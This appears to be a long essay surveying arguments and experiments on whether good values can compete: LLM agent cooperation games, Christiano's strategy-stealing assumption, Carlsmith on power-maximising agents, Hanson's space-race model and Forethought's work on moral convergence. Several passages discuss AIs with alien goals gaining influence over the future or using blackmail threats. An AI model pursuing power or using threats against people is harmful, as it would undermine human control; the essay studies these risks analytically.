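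Pairs of agents that meet many times do better, as the arithmetic suggests. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the method of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) with four newer models and three styles of prompt. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Simulated populations of 12 then evolved until only one attitude was left. When all three attitudes started equally common, cooperation was the most frequent winner in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and aggression was the most frequent winner in none.

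Cooperation did worse when eight of the 12 agents started aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of flipping by mistake. Aggression then took over in 52% to 77% of runs. It would have taken over in 67% by chance alone, since two thirds of the agents started aggressive, and only three of the 12 combinations exceeded that. So mistakes removed much of the advantage of cooperating, but they usually didn't make aggression the better strategy.

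Cooperation also depends on the model. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes seven tournaments in which the game had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Google's models played aggressively in these tournaments, while OpenAI's played cooperatively.

Cooperative behaviour may also be little more than a habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 3,950 games in which six players each held 40 units and could pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, the players could lose everything they had kept. Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five also paid when there was no risk and the money was wasted. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models paid much less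 at zero risk.

Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs. With only six agents, all in one group, selection favoured the model that contributed least. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups selected in this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. With 30 agents who mixed at random in groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly its share. This is consistent with the failure of large groups in the other experiment, because here the population grew while each group still had six players.

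None of these experiments covers the timescales that matter to Bostrom or Millidge. Selection acted on prompts, strategies or the choice between existing models, and those models had already learned about cooperation from human writing. The agents in these games also could not merge or seize control of the rules. The results can show which arrangements sustain cooperation for a while, but not whether AIs that redesigned themselves for thousands of generations would still care about anyone.

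Selection can also change traits that nobody meant to change. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to work on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their instructions. Altered copies of the most profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. When agents paid fines for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When they paid for each token (a small piece of text) but not for mistakes, accuracy fell to 10%, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. In a comparison without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, a change that could have been due to chance.

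Nobody had told the agents how the market worked, so none of them was deliberately trying to save money. Kindness could disappear in the same way if kind agents worked more slowly, or spread if they also happened to make fewer mistakes.

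## Whether agents with good values can hold their own in competition

In Bostrom's account, a power that spends money on good lives grows more slowly than its rivals and eventually loses out to them. But in 2012 Carl Shulman argued that a patient civilisation could put off most of its good works until the competition was over and hardly fall behind its rivals.

Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that set out to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with people who lead happy, interesting lives, and the other wants only to expand as fast as it can. The first can expand at nearly full speed too if it waits until its probes reach the most distant galaxies before it builds anything pleasant. Until then, its only handicap is that each probe must carry instructions for what to do at the end. Shulman guessed that these might slow a probe by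 one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the probe would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, much less than the random delays both sides would suffer from things like meteorites. If his guess were a thousand times too low, the gap would still be only ten light years.

Such a small handicap in speed doesn't matter in our universe, because only a limited number of galaxies are within reach and the race ends before the handicap can have much effect. In an endless universe it would be fatal, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones.

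### Growing first and spending later

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the argument more general in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He thinks evolution favours patience, though people often assume it favours selfishness. Whatever someone wants for the distant future, they have a reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves in the meantime. Patient investors earn more and end up owning more. Christiano expects that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who cared today about what happens then, and that the desire for one's own comfort will have died out.

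Suppose, as in the earlier case of a power that subsidised eudaemonic lives, that one of two equally rich agents grows half a percentage point a year more slowly than the other. Both earn 5%, compounded continuously, but the slower one spends a tenth of its return on things it values, such as hospitals and music. If the gap between their growth rates is *g* and the contest lasts *t* years, the slower agent ends up with this share of their combined wealth:

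1/(1 + eᵍᵗ)

After 1,000 years, its share is again below 1%, at about 0.7%. If it had postponed the spending, it would still own half and could then build as many hospitals as it liked.

Some costs can't be postponed, though. Suppose guarding its values against change lowers the second agent's growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, while its rival has no such expense. The second agent will own about 27% of the total after 1,000 years and 0.7% after 5,000. A one-time loss does much less damage. An agent that loses half its wealth on the first day and then grows as fast as its rival will keep a third of the total. Good values are therefore at the greatest disadvantage when they impose a continuing cost in a long contest.

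Some agents also can't postpone everything they value. Parents who love their children, for example, can't let them go hungry now so that people in a thousand years will be happier. The argument works best for agents that care about the total amount of good in the universe and don't mind when it happens.

Patient altruists don't seem to have won out in history, and Christiano gives two reasons. First, animals follow drives rather than plan for distant goals, so they multiply only if their drives lead them to. Similarly, he thinks organisations that value growth for its own sake expand more readily than those that would have to work out that growth serves their goals. Second, people can't copy their values reliably. A charity that wants to last for generations has to hire new staff, who over the decades will pull its values back towards those of most people in the job market. Machines that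 could plan far ahead and copy their goals exactly would have neither problem, and Christiano thinks selection would then stop favouring some values over others.

In the comments, Dai objected that this assumes a lot. People would have to build such machines before much more evolution took place, and give them the altruistic values that people still had. The machines would then have to survive against rivals with messier designs, which might be more efficient. Christiano thought it more likely than not that people would manage all this, but less than 90% likely.

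Patience also helps fanatics as much as it helps altruists. This doesn't worry Christiano much, because people's wishes for the distant future seem kinder than their everyday ones. He guesses that a mixture of everyone's long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, but not a thousand times. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper written in reply, is sceptical that people with our values would gain disproportionate influence even if there were no fanatics. It concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a precise probability to the future being good. This seems a fair response to Christiano's optimism about where we would end up, but it does less to weaken his claim that altruists can wait without losing out.

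### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano returned to the subject in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which takes its name from an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who owns it. So the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening mark and then steal that strategy.

Christiano assumes that whatever an AI with alien goals could do to influence the long-run future, humans with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much influence. Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If every group does as well as the AI, humans will keep 99% of the influence. They don't need to agree beforehand on what they want, because land,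 money and computers are useful for almost any purpose.

He thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the most important to be that people may not learn how to give AI systems the goals they choose. If every very capable AI wanted to make paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and useless to anyone else. The assumption could also fail because of blackmail. A group with 1% of the world's resources could threaten to destroy everything unless it got half, and the people who held the other 99% couldn't copy that strategy.

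People also want things other than influence over the distant future. If an AI put all its resources into influence and humans put in only a tenth of theirs, its share of influence could rise from 1% to roughly 10%. Christiano treated this as a one-time advantage that didn't change the basic picture, and added that a majority might win some of it back by taxing savers. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could take away much of the future's value. He also worried that an AI that went along with its owner's mistakes would do badly against rivals that exploited those mistakes. Christiano answered that owners would tell the AI to gather resources and keep them in control, rather than dictate each move.

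On the page of Christiano's essay, 23 readers recorded how likely they thought it was that the approximation is good enough. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, so most of them thought he was probably wrong. A few volunteers on one forum can't settle the question, but these readers do think about AI a great deal.

### Waste that everyone would rather avoid

In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith grants that biological humans will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive in almost every job, but he doesn't think this settles whether human values can compete. If you hire a guard to watch over your children, your concern for them directs the guard's work, and it could also direct an AI that replaced the guard. So Carlsmith supposes that people have learned to give AI systems whatever values they like, and asks whether good values would still be at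 a disadvantage.

Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch treats as one. The first is what he calls a negative-sum contest, in which competition leaves every party worse off than some available alternative. Two countries in an arms race, for example, might both prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. Since everyone would gain from restraint, they have a reason to negotiate, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them make promises they can trust. The second, harder problem arises when one side wants the destructive course.

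His example of a negative-sum contest is the race to settle space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998). In Hanson's model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases" such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds, many of which die on the way. Nobody can enforce property rights ahead of the frontier, so the first seed to arrive at an oasis keeps it.

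The number of surviving seeds that a colony can deliver to the next oases is

*G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the resources it has left after building a launch site, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive. Suppose a colony waits until it can afford 1,000 seeds, and one in a hundred survives the trip, so *G* is 10. A rival could leave earlier, when it can afford only 100 seeds. It would still have one survivor, and that survivor would reach fresh stars first. Someone can always gain ground in this way until *G* falls to 1. So Hanson predicts that colonists at the leading edge will move at the highest average speed they can sustain without dying out, and that on average one seed from each colony will survive.

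They would also put enormous effort into making seeds tough. Hanson calculates that at the leading edge a million seeds would be worth as much as a trillion seeds that can penetrate only half as far. In a later and less technical account, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), he says that frontier colonists would devote few resources to luxuries and wouldn't care what happened to an oasis after their seeds had left. Even so, he thinks they could find value and happiness in their lives. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants well.

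Carlsmith describes this as a race in which everyone would prefer to go slower. Hanson's model doesn't assume that preference, only that colonists vary enough, or their values change easily enough, for the fastest to take over the frontier, whatever the first settlers wanted. If the race begins among people who would all rather slow down, an agreement could help them. But after many generations of selection, the colonists at the front may be the ones who like going fast, and none of them would want such an agreement.

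An agreement would therefore have to come early. Hanson thinks the people at home could enforce one while their economy was still growing or innovating quickly, because later, better ships could overtake anyone who broke it. Once growth and innovation slowed, enforcement would become very difficult. In a 1998 mailing-list reply to Dai, Hanson wrote that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead rise roughly exponentially with their lead.

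The farther a single probe can travel, the less time selection would have to work. Hanson assumes that nobody can build a seed that crosses a million light years quickly and reliably in one voyage, so colonists must stop and rebuild many times. But Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation spread over many stars could fairly easily launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe. If most of its probes came directly from one home region, faster colonists would have few generations in which to replace slower ones, and the values of whoever launched the probes would matter much more.

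### Rivals that want the waste

Power-maximising values treat growth and the consumption of resources as ends in themselves. Carlsmith calls them "locust-like", though during the talk he came to regret the word because it makes such beings sound like pests. Suppose burning a galaxy would let you reach the next one 1% sooner. Someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people would usually refuse, and so would someone who wanted to fill it with paperclips. The two could also agree that neither would do it. A power-maximiser would burn the galaxy and have no interest in an agreement to stop.

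It might still accept some bargains, such as agreeing to a border if a war would slow it down. But it wouldn't accept an offer for both sides to burn less, because that would give the other side what it wants in exchange for nothing.

How much this helps a power-maximiser depends on how much speed it gains by wasting fuel. Shulman expected the patient, happier civilisation to burn a lot of fuel early on too, when a little extra speed could gain it far more than it burned. Both sides would burn one galaxy's worth of fuel to gain two other galaxies. They would act differently only when the fuel is worth more than the territory it gains, for instance if burning one galaxy gains half of another. Shulman thought that chances to gain more than was burned would become rarer as the reachable universe filled up, and that the patient civilisation could cut back well before the end. Carlsmith says he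 isn't an expert on the physics and leaves the size of the handicap open.

We also don't know whether anyone would create a power-maximiser. A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that no pure example exists today. Carlsmith replied that agents may still be gradually pushed towards becoming one. A company may at first seek profit so that its owners can live well, and later seek profit for its own sake. If wanting power for its own sake makes an agent even slightly more competitive, selection will tend to produce more agents that want it, even if nobody designs them.

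### Other disadvantages of good values

Carlsmith names several other ways in which good agents could fall behind. Many of them could hold back bad agents too.

Moral rules are the most familiar possible disadvantage for good agents. If good agents won't lie, steal or break promises and their rivals will, the rivals have more options. But plenty of bad ideologies also have strict taboos, and an agent known to keep its word can make deals that a liar can't, at least under the conditions Millidge describes. Moral rules could therefore help or hurt good agents overall. Christiano thinks strong scruples about how to gain resources probably violate his assumption, unless the majority agrees to crush anyone without them.

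A related problem is that the most effective strategy may do harm directly. If slave labour or tyranny turned out to be the best way to grow, a good agent that copied it would create the suffering it wanted to prevent. Planning to do good later wouldn't help, since the harm would come first. Carlsmith thinks the success of liberal democracies over the past century doesn't rule this out, because a hundred years is too small a sample of all the possible political systems. An agent that didn't care about suffering wouldn't have this problem, though it might be just as unwilling to damage whatever it did care about.

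Good agents may also be at a disadvantage because they have fragile dependants. An AI that wants to protect humans has to keep them alive, so an AI that only wants paperclips could threaten it with a plague. Christiano suggests that in an extreme emergency people could go into storage until the danger passed, though he thinks it very unlikely that anyone would need to. He also points out that machines rely on complicated infrastructure, which might be as easy to wreck as an ecosystem. An AI whose goal was to keep a dictator alive would also have a fragile human to protect.

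An agent that doesn't care what its successors value can avoid spending resources on keeping them loyal, which accounts for the 0.1 percentage points in the example above. Shulman expected error correction to make the resources needed tiny. A paperclip-maker would have to spend them too, since a successor that lost interest in paperclips would be useless to it. Only an agent indifferent to its successors' values would avoid the spending, and its victory wouldn't advance its original values, because its descendants might want anything.

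Some values could also be easier to spread by persuasion than others. Christiano imagines that it might be easier to convince people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to pursue something subtler. People with simple, catchy goals could then win converts in ways that others couldn't. He says people could protect themselves from manipulation by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but he doubts that they would accept such a life. Still, I see no reason why bad values would always have the advantage. It would be hard to persuade most people to maximise suffering, however clever the speaker.

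Finally, careless agents may act while careful ones are still thinking. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk worried about a race to launch space probes, which would penalise anyone who wanted to reflect first. This is the most awkward item on the list for MacAskill and Ord, whose plan is to reflect first. But an agent that doesn't check its plans may destroy itself, or discover too late that it has built something it hates. It may also destroy everyone else. The same commenter mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a different state and destroys whatever it reaches. If someone with few resources could start it, the careful majority would need to police all of space. The commenter thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that it was possible.

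Carlsmith admits that his method is slightly unfair, because he can pick whichever rival has the advantage he needs. It would be surprising if good values could compete with every possible value system, but in practice they only have to compete with the rivals they actually face. He also doesn't think competitiveness is a single scale. A value system that beats ours in one setting could lose to ours in another, just as a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose on land.

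### If defence is cheap

A good agent's prospects also depend on whether it can keep what it has. If holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, as in the future that MacAskill considers, a good civilisation can devote a small share of its resources to protection and use the rest as it likes. Power-maximisers might reach many regions first, but they couldn't take the regions it reached before them. If attack takes fewer resources than defence, the good civilisation has to match its rivals' weapons for as long as those rivals remain, a continuing drain like the one that ruined the slower agent in the example. An arms treaty wouldn't help much, because a power-maximiser enjoys building weapons.

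There are reasons to expect defence to take fewer resources than attack. Hanson assumes that sending an invading seed with a good chance of success would take far more resources than fending one off, even for a moderately developed oasis, but he allows that somebody might have the resources for weapons that destroy an oasis from far away. The commenter who raised vacuum decay put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, because everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach in time. Their main doubt was that the most efficient giant structures might be too slow to dodge an attack, which would force defenders to build something less efficient. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence has the advantage, but he sounds much less confident himself.

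The commenter concluded from that 80% that if nobody restrained the power-maximisers, we might lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. That figure follows if they take everything when attack is easier and nothing when defence is easier. Assuming they would take nothing looks too optimistic, because they would still keep any stars they reached first. If they got a tenth of the total even when defence was easier, the expected loss would be 28%. Both numbers rest on one person's guess about technology that nobody has built, but they suggest how much depends on that technology. Easy defence might even serve some of the purposes for which people want a world government.

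Patience and safety can also conflict. Shulman noted that a civilisation might want to spread its energy use over trillions of years, because computers could do more with the same energy once the universe was colder. But it would have to defend its unused fuel all that time. If that proved too difficult, it could use the fuel quickly and get less computation from it.

### What a world of power-maximisers might contain

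Such a world might still have some value. Carlsmith points out that power-maximisers would need to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit one another, so many of them would probably be extremely intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, there might be a great deal of consciousness. He is less hopeful about pleasure. Some people think beauty comes naturally with good function, but he finds little support for this in missiles and factories. Something like friendship might survive between allies who were useful to each other, but he doubts that it would extend to the weak. There could be a huge variety of strategies, as in an ecosystem, but there would still be war. He compares the result to nature today, which some people love and others find appalling.

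An audience member suggested that competition might reward goodness, since companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve those who can pay. If the buyers were unconscious agents trading staples for paperclips, the economy would be rich but empty, as Bostrom feared. Goldstein and Salib, who care about satisfying preferences, would probably be happier with such an economy than Carlsmith is.

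Carlsmith tentatively thinks that unlimited competition could plausibly be so bad that we shouldn't risk it, and that the best futures would need a good deal of prevention, at least against power-maximisers. In the simplest version, nobody would be allowed to create them. Broader versions would limit space settlement, population growth, new technology or weapons. He finds all of this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He also isn't sure prevention is possible, because selection happens at many levels at once, and a regulator would have to foresee conflicts inside its own institutions as well as outside them. When someone remarked that his conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies already do to capitalism, he more or less agreed.

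His narrowest limit, a ban on creating power-maximisers, might be enough if good values can hold their own against everything else. People could then otherwise compete as they pleased. But if scruples, fragile dependants and time spent thinking are all lasting disadvantages, a regulator would have much more to control, and Hanson's objections to such a regulator would have more force.

Limits at home could also leave us weak against aliens who had never accepted any. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that a government could hold evolution back only until it met other expanding civilisations. Carlsmith accepts that we would then lose, or at least get drawn into a wasteful arms race, but he guesses that life is too rare for any aliens to be close enough to meet.

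## Which route would bring values together, and how fast

Even a slight competitive advantage can decide which values win, but it takes a long time to have much effect. In his review on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run. He guesses that they would converge "a lot faster" if central organisations or global mobs could regulate competition. He gives no model or figures, but a very simple model of selection is enough to test his guess.

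### How long selection takes

Suppose everyone holds one of two values, and the group holding the first has an annual growth rate that is higher than the second group's by *s*. Its members may have more children, win more converts or leave less often. If the first group's share of the population is *p*, the ratio of the first group to the second is *p*/(1 − *p*), and selection multiplies that ratio by eˢᵗ over *t* years.

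For a share to rise from 1% to 99%, its odds must grow from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so the rise takes about 9.2/*s* years.

If the gap in growth is 1% a year, the change takes 919 years. If a regulator raises the gap to 20% by taxing people who hold the second value and keeping them out of good jobs and schools, the change takes only 46 years. Starting with one person in a million holding the growing value, instead of one in a hundred, only doubles the time.

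These figures support Hanson only because they are based on a much bigger gap under the regulator than under competition, but competition can create big gaps too. A religious group that doubles every twenty years while everyone else's numbers stay level has an advantage of about 3.5% a year, and would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 265 years. Digital minds could be far quicker. If one type doubles every month and another grows 10% more slowly, the first would make the same change in 11 years, which is less than the regulator took.

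A regulator could also prevent convergence. If one value has a natural advantage of 1% a year and the government subsidises the other by the same amount, *s* is zero and neither gains on the other. Bostrom's taxes and subsidies could work like this, as could MacAskill's population limit. Hanson's guess is therefore mostly about what regulators would want. If they wanted today's values to win, as he suspects many supporters of regulation do, they would speed up convergence on those values.

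### What the model omits

In the model, the same value keeps its advantage for centuries, but new technology can remove or reverse that advantage. With a gap of 1%, a value that starts at 1% reaches only about 7% after 200 years. If an invention then gives its rival the same advantage for the next 200 years, the value falls back to 1%. A regulator that needs only 46 years is much less likely to be interrupted.

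The model also leaves out the appearance of new values. Suppose that each year 0.2% of the people who hold the winning value switch to another. With a 1% advantage, the winning value would level off at about 80% of the population, where it would lose people as fast as it gained them. With a 20% advantage, it would level off at 99%. Strong regulation would therefore make convergence more complete as well as faster. Frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes common, could stop convergence even earlier.

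Finally, the model can't distinguish belief from obedience. If a government fines people for praying, the churches will soon be empty, but many people may still believe and would go back if the fines stopped. But obedience sometimes turns into belief. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives two examples. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US federal government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the Church's president reported a divine revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War. In both examples, outside power changed people's values within a few generations.

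### Would reflection lead to agreement?

MacAskill would rather have values spread through a long reflection than through force or competition. But he and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would bring everyone to the same values.

They ask whether to expect "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", in which most people with power would come to the right view of what makes the future good and care enough to act on it. These people would have to want what is best, whatever it turned out to be. For example, a woman who gives to the poor would count if she would switch to another cause on learning that it did more good, but not if she gives only because she likes helping the poor.

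The standard is demanding because the essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If people did converge in this way, even a world dictator might do very well, since the dictator would work out what was best and want to do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this.

People already agree on a good deal, such as the value of health, wealth and freedom. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital today. With much better technology, the first might want to create minds in permanent, undifferentiated bliss, and the second might see almost no value in them. People have also done very little moral reflection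 so far, and small differences in how they reason could lead to much larger disagreements as they reflect more.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think we can learn much from past moral progress either. Liberal values may have spread because of historical luck, because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that trade with one another have reasons to conform. None of these causes would necessarily continue after AGI. Some progress also happened because mistreated people organised and protested, but chickens can't do that, and developers might design digital minds that never complain.

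Advice from superintelligent AI could help a great deal with factual disagreements. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But people might choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do now, or ignore advice they dislike. If you were buying your partner a birthday present and suspected that after a thousand years of ethical reflection you would give the money to strangers instead, you would probably still buy the present.

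Another hope is that wealth will make people more altruistic, because there is only so much anyone can usefully spend on themselves. Forethought agrees that a larger share of resources would probably go to altruistic ends, but is not convinced that most would. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. In future, the rich may also have more to buy for themselves. Some might want to own as many galaxies as possible just for the sake of having them, and no amount of wealth would satisfy that desire.

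### With or without moral facts

The essay's main argument is meant to hold whether or not there are objective facts about morality. If there are, as moral realists believe, careful thinkers might well reach the same moral beliefs. But the truth would probably strike most people as very strange, so they might not want to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who believes an act is wrong must feel some reluctance to do it. If so, people may avoid learning inconvenient moral truths. If not, they may learn them without changing what they do, just as some of us accept that we should give more to charity but don't give more.

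If there are no such facts, what is good may depend on what each person would want after reflecting in the way they think best. People would then have more reason to act on their conclusions, but less reason to reach the same ones. Even two people who wanted to create as much happiness as possible might disagree about which experiences are happiest, or which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They might also disagree about how to reflect. One might trust her first intuitions while the other trusted a simple theory, and one might stop reflecting when the conclusions became too strange.

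Moorhouse and MacAskill find two extremes more plausible than the middle position many people take. At one extreme, something about the world would lead all careful thinkers, including aliens and AIs, to the same values, and at the other there would be almost no convergence. On the middle position, humans would agree with one another after enough reflection, but aliens and AIs would not agree with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less plausible because they think the values humans share are too vague to lead everyone to such a specific set of values.

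The essay's pessimism depends heavily on its narrow target. People would need to agree on much less if a good future that falls far short of the best were enough. They can disagree about the best possible experience and still agree not to torture anyone and to leave one another in peace. The essay gives a strong reason to doubt that reflection would produce one set of values, but reflection could be worthwhile even if it only removed factual mistakes and obvious errors of reasoning.

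People who would agree under good conditions may also never reach those conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the obstacles "blockers". Humanity might die out, or competition might settle the future before anyone makes a deliberate choice, as in Assadi's evolutionary future. A false idea might be so persuasive that almost everyone who considered it adopted it and refused to think further. Or the people in charge might make permanent decisions too early, leaving later generations unable to create a very good future even if they wanted to.

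### Trading instead of agreeing

If people's values don't converge, they might still trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He owns a tiny part of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because their owners would rather have the money. People can trade for moral reasons in the same way. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob could start recycling if Annie stopped littering, and both would think the world had improved.

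Trades like this could be enormous in the far future. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a small minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups could also share resources. If one cares about bliss and another about wisdom, they could create people who are both very happy and very wise. Superintelligent AI might help by finding good deals and writing contracts that nobody could break.

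Trade works less well between groups that always want more of the same resources. Once the majority is very rich, it may want the distant galaxies too. Similar groups can have especially little to offer each other. Two religions that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods would gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with environmentalists, who mostly want to protect nature.

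Trade also requires someone to trade with. If only a few people hold power, none of them may have the right moral view, and a majority might ban the things a minority values most. MacAskill compares such a ban to the laws against psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which someone who cares only about pleasure might see as banning the best goods available.

Threats are the greatest danger. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gave her part of his wealth. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he pays, he has less to spend on doing good. Even a few threats, if carried out, could do great damage if terrible things are easier to create than wonderful ones. For example, suppose a given amount of resources can do ten times as much harm as good. If people used 5% of all resources to carry out threats, the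 harm would cancel more than half of the good that the other 95% could do.

In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill says trade and compromise are the most likely route to a near-best future. His best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be 5–10% as good as it could be, whereas in his book he put it below 1%. Both figures are rough. His case for optimism also sets aside the risk of futures with vast amounts of suffering, even though that risk matters a lot when threats are possible.

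### Farming and the end of slavery

To learn what has changed people's values so far, we need historical cases rather than arguments about superintelligent advisers. In Assadi's example of farming, competition caused most of the change, and nobody chose the result.

Skeletons suggest that taking up farming was bad for early farmers' health. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review in which 14 analyses, covering several continents, found that people became shorter. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* describes the likely causes, including famine, a narrower diet and infections that spread in permanent settlements. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 adult skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and found that growth suffered after farming arrived, then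 took about 6,000 years to recover.

Farming did not make people less healthy everywhere, and in some places they stayed the same height or grew taller. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* links farming to a population boom and poorer health in general, but describes newer research that found much smaller differences in many regions. Still, the evidence broadly supports Assadi's account. A change like this can also be very slow. If farmers had outgrown foragers by only 0.1% a year, they would have taken about 9,200 years to go from 1% of the population to 99%.

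Slavery lost its legal standing much faster. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Within another century and a half, almost every other country had outlawed it too.

Historians disagree about why Britain turned against slavery. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that it did so once its Caribbean colonies had become less important to its economy. Seymour Drescher replied in the 1970s that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it, so economic interest can't explain the ban. Christopher Leslie Brown gives chance a larger part. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades, but he thinks they began to campaign against it only because the crisis of the American Revolution made opposing slavery a way to restore the nation's moral reputation. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, most successfully in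 Haiti.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that abolition was far from inevitable. He gives much of the credit to a few campaigners, especially Quakers such as Benjamin Lay, who spent years shaming slave owners in his own community. If MacAskill is right, moral argument can change the world, but only with luck.

### Has deliberation changed values much?

Hanson set out his doubts about this in August 2022, in *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*. He compared morality with statistics and with how people arrange their homes. When a scientist uses a statistical test, we can usually find out who invented it and how its use spread, so we know that statisticians deserve some credit for the result. Our homes are also better than our ancestors' homes, but mainly because they are bigger and we can afford nicer things, so experts in arranging homes deserve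 little of the credit.

Hanson thinks moral progress is more like the second case. Each generation quotes new authors, but people defend their behaviour with arguments much like those known long before. Ancient writers had probably criticised slavery and the unequal treatment of women. He concludes that people mostly use moral arguments to justify what they would have done anyway. He thinks most apparent progress came from greater wealth and safety, or from random drift that we approve of because we judge the past by our own standards.

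The treatment of animals fits his view quite well. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* quotes a Buddhist text against eating meat and points out that people were defending animals thousands of years ago, yet factory farming exists today. Knowing a good argument is clearly not enough to change how people treat animals.

But an old argument can still have new effects. The campaign against British slavery succeeded by putting a familiar objection to people who had ignored it, then organising them. Hanson's comparison with statistics would not capture this, because it tests for new ideas, not for old ones that reach more people. His evidence counts against giving moral philosophers most of the credit, but much less against MacAskill's account, which mainly credits campaigners.

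The psychological evidence is weak on both sides. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examined claims that moral progress happens because many people reason their way to better beliefs. Some philosophers cite experiments in which people judged two dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In one experiment, the order of the dilemmas changed the average answer by only half a point on a seven-point scale. That change is tiny compared with deciding that slavery is wrong, and nobody knows whether such changes last or add up.

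Historical cases are no easier to interpret. Even if better information and better moral views spread through a country at the same time, the information may not have changed people's views. The people who learned the facts may not be the ones who changed their minds, or people may have changed their minds first and then become curious about the facts. Rising incomes might also have caused both changes. Rehren and Blunden conclude that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress in this direct way.

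They deliberately leave aside an indirect route, in which argument convinces a few people and their views then spread through prestige, law or social pressure. Abolition looks more like this. Campaigners persuaded Parliament, and many other countries then gave up slavery under British pressure, according to Forethought's essay. So abolition is a poor example of the whole world coming to share a value through free deliberation. Argument may have helped to choose the value, but a powerful state did much to spread it, as Hanson's guess about speed would suggest.

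### Are values converging now?

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the long movement away from slavery, torture and conquest is evidence that people are slowly discovering moral truths. In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson replies that national wealth explains the pattern better. Richer countries have more liberal values, countries become more liberal as they grow richer, and a sudden jump in wealth brings a jump in these values. He adds that rational learners shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds, because they would already have made any change they could predict. A steady trend over centuries therefore doesn't look much like learning. He also doubts that values have converged, since everyone's values may have changed without becoming more alike.

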